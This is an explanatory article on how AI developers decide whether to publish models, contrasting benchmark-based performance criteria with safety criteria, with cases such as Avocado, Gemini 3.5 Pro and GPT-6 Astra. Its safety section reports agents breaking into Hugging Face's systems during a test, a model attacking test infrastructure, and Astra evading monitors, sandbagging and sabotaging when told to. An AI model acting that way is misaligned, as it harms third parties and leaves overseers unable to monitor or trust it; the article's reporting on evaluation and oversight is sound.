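# Performance-based and safety-based criteria for publishing AI models

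## What it means to publish a model and to set a criterion for it

A release criterion is a condition that an AI model must meet before its developer makes it available to anyone outside the organization. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic train general-purpose models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and then decide whether to release them to the public. The decision usually depends on how good the model is, often compared with models already on the market, and on how much harm it could do. Conditions about ability are called performance criteria, and conditions about harm are called safety criteria. Meta held back Avocado and Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro because of weak scores, while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed safety tests.

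### From training to the public

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes weeks or months of pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from text, images and other data, followed by post-training, in which developers refine its behavior and test it until it meets their specifications. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Forms of release differ mostly in who holds the weights and who may send requests to the machines that run them.

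A model's first users are often the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the stages in detail. During research, the model runs in an isolated environment and is trained without an internet connection. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk because the model's actions now affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and what staff see in daily use informs the decision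 on publication.

For a release criterion, publishing or releasing a model means making it available outside the developer, through a product, a paid interface or downloadable weights. Internal use does not count as publication. Bengio and colleagues use "deployment" for putting a system to work, inside or outside the company, and "release" for giving others access to the model itself, though the two words overlap in ordinary usage.

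Beyond that boundary, access comes in degrees. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the release options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Toward the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, but the developer has less control over how people use it.

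A developer that wants to release a model cautiously can do so in stages or limit who has access. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. More recently, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has reserved some advanced capabilities for people it has vetted, namely security defenders in a program called Daybreak and life scientists using a model called Rosalind.

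With general access, anyone can sign up to use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The weights stay on the developer's machines. Researchers call this kind of arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes its appeal as letting the developer enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke access.

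Open weights remove that control because anyone can download the model, run it privately, modify it and pass it on. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* similarly warns developers that the original developer cannot in effect shut down systems that others build on the weights. Even a plan to open up gradually can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to publish the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked after 12 days.

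A developer can partly undo a mistaken release through an API, but a mistaken release of weights is permanent. Bengio and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need testing beyond the usual methods, because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. The original model's refusal rate is little use for predicting how a copy will behave after someone has retrained it to stop refusing.

### What benchmarks and safety evaluations measure

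A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares it to a class exam, because every model answers the same questions and the graders apply criteria they chose beforehand. This makes benchmarks convenient for ranking models and tracking progress from year to year, and performance criteria rely heavily on them.

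Safety evaluations are more varied. Some test only the model's output. For example, an evaluator might ask a chatbot about virulence factors, the traits that make a pathogen dangerous, to find out whether it can supply information a weapon-maker would need. Others test what people can do with the model. In red-teaming, testers try to get past its safeguards. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the difference in their results measures how much the model helped. A model may also misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers three ways to check for this: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which deliberately stresses the model to expose bad behavior.

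The same test can inform both performance-based and safety-based criteria. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Bengio and colleagues report scores on it as a sign of how capable leading models have become, while CSET lists it among the tools for assessing how much chemistry and biology knowledge a chatbot can provide. A high score favors publication under a performance-based criterion, but under a safety-based one it is a reason for closer scrutiny and may count against publication.

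Both sorts of test are also proxies. To judge whether a model would help with a biological attack, for example, evaluators may measure how well volunteers plan a hypothetical one. CSET cites one such study, in which differences in the volunteers' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did. Benchmark scores can rise without a matching gain in real use if a developer trains toward the test or the questions get into the training data.

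### The five parts of a criterion

A criterion for publishing a model that people can check has five parts: a measure, a comparator, a threshold, the evidence required, and a person or body who decides. Outsiders could not tell whether a developer had broken a criterion such as "We release our models when they are ready."

The measure is what the developer counts or observes, such as the share of programming tasks a model completes or the share of dangerous requests it carries out. The comparator is what the result is judged against, which may be a fixed level, the developer's previous model, a rival's model, or everything already available to the public. Comparing a model's risk with what existing models and tools already make possible gives its marginal risk.

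A threshold can be a number or a description. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, 2026, illustrates the second kind. Under the company's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human direction. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met this description. The finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards but did not by itself rule out publication. A description like this can cover a danger that no single score would capture, but it leaves room for argument about, for example, how many systems count as "many".

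A criterion specifies what evidence is needed to show that a model meets the threshold. A developer might accept its own test results, require outside testing, or consider evidence other than tests. The sources of evidence in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include evaluations of the model, outside research, expert advice, experience with earlier models and investigations of serious incidents. The most demanding requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) describes them as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

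Finally, somebody has to apply the criterion. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ruled out deploying a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until its risks were "sufficiently minimized". Because "sufficiently" is open to interpretation, it matters a good deal who makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended which safeguards were needed, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversaw the process. The people who weighed the evidence therefore could not stop a launch on their own authority.

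A performance criterion sets a minimum for what the model can do, very often a competitor's score, while a safety criterion sets a maximum for the harm the model could cause, or for some stand-in for that harm. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can solve it, but failing to find a dangerous behavior is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since the testers may not have looked in the right place.

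### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and applies one criterion of each kind. All the figures here are invented.

| Part | Performance criterion | Safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of benchmark tasks solved | Share of dangerous requests the model complies with |
| Comparator | Best rival model, at 75% | A fixed limit |
| Threshold | More than 75% | No more than 2% |
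| Evidence required | 200 tasks, same conditions for both models | 1,000 requests, run by outside testers |
| Who decides | Head of product | Safety committee |
| Result | 78%: met | 3%: not met |

The developer should publish the model according to the performance criterion but not according to the safety criterion. These conclusions are consistent because the two figures measure different things. Raising the benchmark score to 90% would not change how many dangerous requests the model complies with.

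The evidence row affects how confident we can be in each verdict. On a 200-task benchmark, 78% against 75% means 156 tasks solved against 150, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the safety test, the model complied with 30 requests when the limit was 20. A model whose true rate was exactly 2% would comply with that many or more only about one time in fifty. In this case, the evidence for the safety failure is stronger than the evidence for the performance success, even though the model passed on performance by three percentage points and failed on safety by only one.

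Whether a model meets each criterion can also change for different reasons. If the rival company publishes an update next week that scores 80%, the model no longer meets the performance criterion, although the model itself has not changed. The update does not affect the model's 3% rate or the safety limit. To meet the safety criterion, the developer has to act, for example by adding a filter that cuts the rate to 1.5%. But a filter on the developer's servers does not apply to downloaded weights. The same model could therefore meet the limit through an API and exceed it as open weights, so a safety criterion has to specify the form of release it covers.

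Any model that faces these two criteria falls into one of four cells.

| | Safe: complies with 2% or less | Unsafe: complies with more than 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Better: scores above 75%** | Meets both criteria | Meets the performance criterion only (the invented model) |
| **Worse: scores 75% or less** | Meets the safety criterion only | Meets neither |

Whether a developer requires performance, safety or both, it publishes a model that is both safe and better than its competitors, and withholds one that is neither. The choice of criterion matters only in the other two cases. A developer that considers only performance also publishes leading models that exceed the safety limit, while one that considers only safety also publishes safe models that a competitor has already beaten. A developer that requires both publishes neither kind.

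### "Performance-based" in regulation

Regulators use "performance-based" in another sense, and the two are easy to confuse. *Performance-based regulation*, a page by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines it as an approach that focuses on measurable outcomes rather than prescribed processes, techniques or procedures. The regulator sets the required result, and the plant operator decides how to achieve it. A prescriptive or design-based rule instead dictates the method.

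The outcome that a performance standard requires is very often safety. In a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, an author recalls frequently hearing at the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." The paper also quotes a court's remark that a rule about outcomes can be close in practice to a rule about means, since requiring that a driver be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring that the car have lights.

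In the regulators' sense, the 2% limit in the worked example is performance-based because it sets a result and lets the developer choose how to reach it, such as by retraining the model or filtering its answers. A rule that every model must have a particular kind of filter would be design-based. Both would be safety criteria, and neither concerns beating a rival on a benchmark.

The regulatory sense of "performance-based" has already entered AI policy. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020), then director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies to prefer "performance-based and flexible approaches" and argued that rigid technical specifications would mostly fail because AI changes too fast. This advice concerns how to write rules and does not support making superior scores a condition of release. Engineers face the same ambiguity.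 Slides from a May 2025 meeting of the Software Certification Consortium (2025) list "confusion from different usages of the term" and specify safety as the intended outcome. The slides carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the nuclear regulator's position.

The NRC's conditions for using its approach are also relevant to release decisions. There must be something measurable to monitor and an objective way to judge it, and missing the criterion, while undesirable, must not in itself create an immediate safety concern. A test before publication can meet the last condition because the developer can withhold a model that fails. If a failure is discovered after the weights are public, everyone who downloaded them already has the failed model.

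## Publishing a model when it outperforms others

A developer that wants to publish only superior models has to choose which models to compare them with. In March 2026, Meta had a model, code-named Avocado, that was better than the company's previous model but worse than Google's newest. Whether Avocado was ready to publish depended on which of the two Meta compared it with.

### Choosing the comparator

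A developer's own previous model is usually the easiest to outperform. A company that publishes every improvement gives its existing customers a better model each time, even if it is a year behind its competitors. The standard rises only when the company itself makes progress.

Comparing with rivals is harder to plan for, because training takes months and a team has to guess what competitors will have published by the time it finishes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described this problem on an earnings call in July 2026. According to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), he wanted Google's next generation of models to compete at the level of "where the frontier will be when Gemini 4 comes out". In the industry's usage, the frontier means the most capable models at a given time. People who call a model better than the competition often don't say whether it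 beats the best rival or only one of them.

A developer that publishes open weights might compare its model only with other open-weight models. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own machines cannot use a model that runs only on another company's servers. For that hospital, a new model that beats the best open-weight model is an improvement even if several closed models score higher.

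With a fixed score, say 80% on a chosen coding benchmark, the team knows the target from the start and competitors can't change it. But a score that looked impressive when the team chose it may be ordinary by the time training ends.

A company that sells models of several sizes can also compare a large model with its own smaller one. The large model costs more to run, so the company has little reason to publish it if customers would barely notice the improvement. Google reportedly dropped versions of Gemini 3.5 Pro for this reason.

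### Stated ambitions and reported practice

No major AI developer appears to have published a rule that it will release a model only if the model outperforms others. Companies' published safety frameworks set conditions about risk, while executives mostly state ambitions about performance. Pichai told the same analysts that Google was "both very committed and very confident of being at the frontier", which leaves open what Google would do with a model that fell short. The company promised only to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro "as soon as it's ready".

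Most of what outsiders know about this practice comes from journalists, whose sources are usually anonymous employees. Journalists tend to report what a model was compared with, sometimes how performance was measured, and rarely how well the model had to perform to be published. They also hear about performance criteria mainly when a model fails one, because a model that passes is released. A company may also delay a model for several reasons at once, and weak scores are the easiest of these to describe.

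Press reports about withheld models can reveal little about the standard a model had to meet, as two cases from 2025 show. In April, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, while it was still in training. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release until the fall or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model and some staff doubted that it was far enough ahead of earlier versions to justify publishing. Meta moved on to other models without releasing it. In June, The Information reported that Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, was holding back a reasoning model called R2 because he was not satisfied with its performance. The Financial Times later attributed the delay to trouble with training on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek released updates to an older model instead and had not released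 R2 by the end of the year. Meta seems to have compared Behemoth with its predecessor, but it is hard to identify any standard for R2 beyond Liang's own judgment.

### Avocado

On March 12, 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed the release of its Avocado model from March to at least May. In the passage quoted by the technology writer John Gruber (2026), the newspaper's sources said that Avocado had fallen short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. It had beaten Meta's previous model and Gemini 2.5, which Google released in March 2025, but not Gemini 3.0, from November 2025. Reuters's own source also placed Avocado between the two Gemini models and expected a launch in May or June.

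These accounts rank the models without giving scores, so readers can't tell how far Avocado trailed Gemini 3.0. They do indicate that Avocado had reached a level that Google passed between four and twelve months earlier. This comparison may understate Google's lead, because Google had published Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, a month before the Times story. A rule of publishing only a model that beats the best rival would therefore already have required more than beating Gemini 3.0.

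The Times also reported that leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run Meta's own products, but had not decided anything. Gruber could not reconcile this with a delay of only two months, and suspected that Avocado was in worse shape than such a short delay would suggest. Another interpretation is that Gemini was a real alternative for Meta's users as well as a competitor on a leaderboard. If Meta could put Gemini into its apps, releasing a weaker Avocado would have given users a worse assistant than the one Meta could license.

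In public, Meta set a lower standard. Mark Zuckerberg had told investors in January that he expected the first models to be good but, more importantly, to show how fast the company was improving. After the Times story, a spokesperson repeated this in a statement included in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns*, and added that Meta would "steadily push the frontier over the course of the year". Meta could keep that promise even if its first model ranked behind its rivals' models, provided the next ones were better.

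Zuckerberg revealed a new family of models called Muse and its first member, Spark, the month after the delay story, according to Peers in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*. The timing suggests that Spark is the model formerly code-named Avocado, and it arrived before the earliest date in the Times report. By early September, a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, had passed every Google model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely watched composite of benchmark scores, according to Shao (2026) in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted "gemini who?" on X in response.

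### Gemini 3.5 Pro

By then Google had gone all summer without publishing its own flagship model. In a blog post on May 19, 2026, the company said that staff were already using Gemini 3.5 Pro and that it looked forward to "rolling it out next month". The model did not launch in June, and on July 16 Bloomberg reported that Google was still trying to improve it, particularly at coding. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) summarizes the report, which according to Reuters drew on ten current and former insiders. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026) reports that Google changed Gemini's training data in late June to try to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing.

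In July, a user's screenshot showed Gemini 3.5 Pro on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, according to *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), a story on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The user said the model disappeared after half an hour. The story also cites an August report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved the model altogether. On September 3, Google's website still listed it as "coming soon".

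These accounts compare the model with rivals' models and with Google's own. Bloomberg's sources spoke of making its coding more competitive with rivals. Shao reports that the Wall Street Journal found Google had discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough over Flash, Google's line of smaller, cheaper and faster models. The comparison with Flash became more demanding over the summer because Google released four Flash models in 106 days, and the Pro model was supposed to be better than each of them.

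Besides the model's scores, Bloomberg blamed the delay on the many layers of people involved in preparing a release and on rival factions inside Google that were each building their own coding tools. The news site Axios reported poor morale at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. When asked about the delay, a Google spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that the model had missed its goals, and said that the company was releasing a wide range of models quickly.

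That last part was true, and it shows how narrow the criterion was. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google published on September 2, was Google's best model on the Artificial Analysis index, but it ranked only tenth. Google could not have released it under a rule against publishing any model that trailed its rivals. The company apparently applied a stricter standard to the model its reputation was meant to rest on than to the one Pichai called its "workhorse".

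Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, after the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (Li, 2026). *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google claimed the top scores on certain coding and office-work benchmarks and said Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several. Despite these claims, Google first gave Argon only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, and it took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. Paying subscribers got access on October 13 (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, Google, 2026), nearly a year after the previous flagship generation.

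### Grok 4.5

On June 28, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.5, a model from his company xAI, had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, two of his other businesses, ahead of a wider release. He wrote that early tests showed performance "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", meaning Anthropic's Claude Opus. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* also reports that he plans to release models trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year.

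Musk presented Grok 4.5's closeness to one strong competitor as good news and a reason to release it, without claiming that it beat every rival. A monthly release schedule would also be hard to combine with a rule that each model must take the lead, because in some months the new model would fall short. Grok 4.5 did reasonably well in outside rankings, and by August it stood above Gemini on the Artificial Analysis index, as 凤凰网 notes. Under the standard that reportedly delayed Avocado, xAI might have had to wait until Grok 4.5 clearly beat Opus.

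### Superiority and non-inferiority

Researchers have developed precise statistical tests for "better than" and "about as good as", largely for drug trials. A superiority test checks whether the new model is really better than the comparator. A non-inferiority test checks whether any shortfall is within a small margin that the developer chose in advance.

Write $p_N$ for the share of questions of a given kind that the new model would answer correctly in the long run, $p_C$ for the comparator's share, and $d = p_N - p_C$ for the true lead. A benchmark provides only an estimate of the lead, $\hat d$, because it contains a limited number of questions. The standard error, SE, is the typical size of the chance error in that estimate. By a common convention, a developer can claim superiority if

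$$\hat d - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} > 0$$

and non-inferiority with margin $m$ if

$$\hat d - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} > -m.$$

The left-hand side in both is the same cautious estimate of the lead, which allows for chance. With a cut-off of 1.96, a new model exactly as good as the comparator will pass the superiority test by chance about 2.5% of the time.

Take again a new model that scores 78% and a rival that scores 75%, and suppose that each has answered its own separate set of 500 questions. The standard error is

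$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{500} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{500}} \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 percentage points. The three-point lead is thus about 1.1 standard errors, well short of 1.96. Two equally good models would produce a lead at least this large in the new model's favor about 13% of the time.

For the same lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, each model would have to answer

$$n = (0.78 \times 0.22 + 0.75 \times 0.25) \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}530$$

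questions. Even this is optimistic as a plan. If the true lead is three points, the measured lead will come out below three about half the time, and the model will then fail. To have an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 3,130 questions per model. Smaller leads are much more expensive to confirm. At 76% against 75%, the number needed to reach 1.96 rises to about 14,200.

The 500-question result seems to support non-inferiority better than superiority. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the three-point lead leaves about minus 2.3 points, so the new model passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of three points but fails one with a margin of two. A developer could publish under the rule "no more than three points worse than the best rival", but would have to keep testing or training under the rule "better than the best rival".

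Equal scores are weaker evidence that two models perform equally well than they seem. If both models had scored 75% on their 500 questions, the new one could still plausibly be more than five points worse, so it would fail a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin. Shao reports a similar tie between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Each passed about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, which tests whether coding agents can turn a short request into a working change to existing software, and their error ranges overlapped. This comparison did not detect a difference, but to call Flash non-inferior, someone would have to choose a margin and show that the error range for the difference between their scores stays within it.

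However, Flash averaged $2.36 per task and Opus $11.84, and non-inferiority is most useful as a release criterion when prices differ like this. Many customers would accept a model that is two points worse at a fifth of the price. The developer then sets the margin by judging how much quality the saving is worth, though different customers would choose different margins.

Allowing a margin can let performance decline over successive releases when each model is compared with the developer's previous one. If a company permits each release to be up to three points worse than the one before, then after five releases its model could be 15 points worse than the original, even though every release passed. Comparing each new model with a fixed reference prevents this.

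### Testing both models on the same questions

Developers usually test the two models they are comparing on the same questions, which makes a lead easier to confirm. If each model got different questions, one might lead only because its questions were easier. On a shared set, the lead depends only on the questions that one model solves and the other fails.

Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the new model solves and $c$ the share that only the comparator solves. The lead is $b - c$, and its standard error is

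$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}.$$

If two models score 78% and 75% on the same 500 questions, they answer 390 and 375 correctly, a difference of 15. The models could disagree on only 15 questions or on many more and still produce that difference, and these cases can lead to different conclusions about whether the first model outperforms the second.

| Design, with scores of 78% and 75% | Only the new model solves | Only the comparator solves | Lead in standard errors | Questions needed to reach 1.96 |
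|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 500 questions, few disagreements | 30 | 15 | 2.2 | about 380 |
| Same 500 questions, more disagreements | 65 | 50 | 1.4 | about 980 |
| Separate sets of 500 questions | – | – | 1.1 | about 1,530 |

In the first row the new model passes the superiority test, although each model's score is the same in all three rows. To judge a claimed win on a shared benchmark, a reader therefore needs to know not only the two scores but also how often the models disagreed, or to have the results question by question. If the models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 180 of the 500 questions, and testing them on the same questions would bring no benefit. In practice models tend to fail the same questions, so the benefit is often large.

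### Which measures count

All of this assumes one benchmark. Developers test on many, and a criterion that a model passes by winning on any one of them is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose that the new model and its rival are equally good at everything, that the developer compares them on ten independent measures, and that each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false win. (This corresponds to a cut-off of about 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96.) The chance of at least one false win is

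$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

With the stricter cut-off, the figure is still about 22%. A model that does well on one coding test will probably do well on another, and this overlap between real benchmarks usually lowers the chance of a lucky pass. But a developer that tests several candidate models against the same standard gets another chance at a lucky pass with each one.

A developer that compares models on several measures can reduce the risk of a false win by demanding stronger evidence on each one. If it cuts the error rate per measure to 0.5%, the chance of any false win among ten falls to about 5%. Requiring a win on all ten is too strict, because a model that was better on every measure, with an 80% chance of showing it each time, would pass all ten only about 11% of the time. The simplest remedy is to name one main measure before testing and treat the rest as background, which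 also makes it harder to report only the favorable scores.

A composite such as the Artificial Analysis index replaces many comparisons with one, but someone still has to choose its components and their weights, and those choices can reverse a ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked tenth on the index in the same week that it matched Opus 5 on DeepSWE.

Google's announcement of Argon is similarly ambiguous. A model that beats GPT-6 Astra "on several" benchmarks meets a criterion of outperforming it on at least one, but may not meet a criterion of outperforming it overall. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found the model's performance lacking in internal testing. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate. Mills treats the dispute as an example of the gap between benchmark scores and real use.

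## Publishing a model when its risks are judged acceptable

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Less than four weeks later, the company cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how that model behaved in tests. A safety criterion can produce both decisions because it concerns the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards.

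### From a named harm to a decision

Most large developers now follow roughly the same steps. They name a harm, describe the ability that would make it likely, test the model for that ability, add safeguards, judge the remaining risk and decide whether to publish the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares developers' published safety frameworks and finds much of this sequence in them. Of the twelve frameworks it examined in 2025, nine set capability thresholds and nine gave conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra through all of these steps in about a month and described most of the process publicly.

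OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was still applying to Astra in September 2026, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if the ability can be measured and could plausibly lead to such harm. The harm must also be impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or irreversible. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

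This is a high threshold, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, sets a much lower one. It covers any single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would count as severe under that framework but fall far below the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*.

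The next step is a capability threshold. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model has "High" capability if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, for example by giving someone with basic scientific training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. A model has "Critical" capability if it would open a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well, whether or not it plans to publish the model.

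Testing rarely shows clearly which side of a threshold a model is on. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and would act as if the model had it. The governance framework had already described this practice. It treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, because better tools or prompts may later improve the same model's performance.

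By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

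OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its 2025 framework committed it to "halt further development" until it had. In practice, the company paused some activities and continued others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models, and a longer hold on the largest planned run while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI introduced the new requirements piece by piece over several weeks, so it is hard to say exactly when a Critical standard was in place and development could properly resume.

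Safeguards for Astra had to address both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI built a trap from the hardest tasks in that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked it in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added automatic filters, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. In a test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

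Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how much risk the developer will accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without safeguards would add a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and that the developer will accept 0.01%. The safeguards then have to stop 99% of such attacks. If they stop only 91.5%, the remaining risk is about 8.5 times the limit. Attackers can also try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time.

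OpenAI uses filters and account monitoring on top of the model's own refusals, so fewer attacks should get through than the 8.5% suggests. But its test for this step is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, with no probability given. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, mainly objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state the level of assurance they must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The critique also calls the framework better organized than its predecessor and praises its attention to misaligned models inside the company.

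OpenAI judged Astra's risks acceptable and published it with a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI gave more weight to how rarely Astra misbehaved when nobody had told it to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, the monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as for Sol. OpenAI's judgment is defensible, though monitors that Astra can evade will also undercount its misbehavior.

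### What the wording commits a company to

Cybersecurity is useful for comparing frameworks because the large developers all worry about it but have written very different rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber rules of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 took an unusual approach to a different danger, dishonesty. The company said it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise holds to be true.

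| Company and version | Operative wording | What a tester can measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, High (cyber) | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Whether the model completes an attack unaided | Which targets are reasonably hardened |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical (self-improvement) | A new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | Elapsed time | What counts as a generation |
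| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (cyber) | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Parts of the estimate, such as success rates in simulated attacks | How much harm is severe, and how much of it the model adds |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (cyber) | No threshold | Abilities, which Anthropic still tests | Whether any result calls for new safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 (dishonesty) | "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK | Share of dishonest answers | Whether the benchmark captures the lies that matter |

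xAI's limit is the easiest of these to check. Anyone with access to the model and the test can calculate the rate, and 51% fails. It is also lax. A model that lied in 45% of the test's situations would pass, even if its predecessor had lied in only 20%, and nothing in the number explains why half is acceptable. Most of the judgment went into choosing the test and the limit, which happened before anyone had a model to release.

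OpenAI and Google DeepMind make more of the judgment after a model exists. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describe how much additional harm would result. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's rule. For instance, a model might be able to automate attacks on well-defended targets, but the expected damage could be small because very few criminals have access to it.

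The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, by contrast, removed sophisticated cyberattacks as a risk category. An earlier version had listed them as a possible serious risk but said that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present", and the new version did not settle the question. It also dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic may still hold back a model it finds dangerous, but the policy no longer commits it in advance to any safeguard when a model becomes good at hacking.

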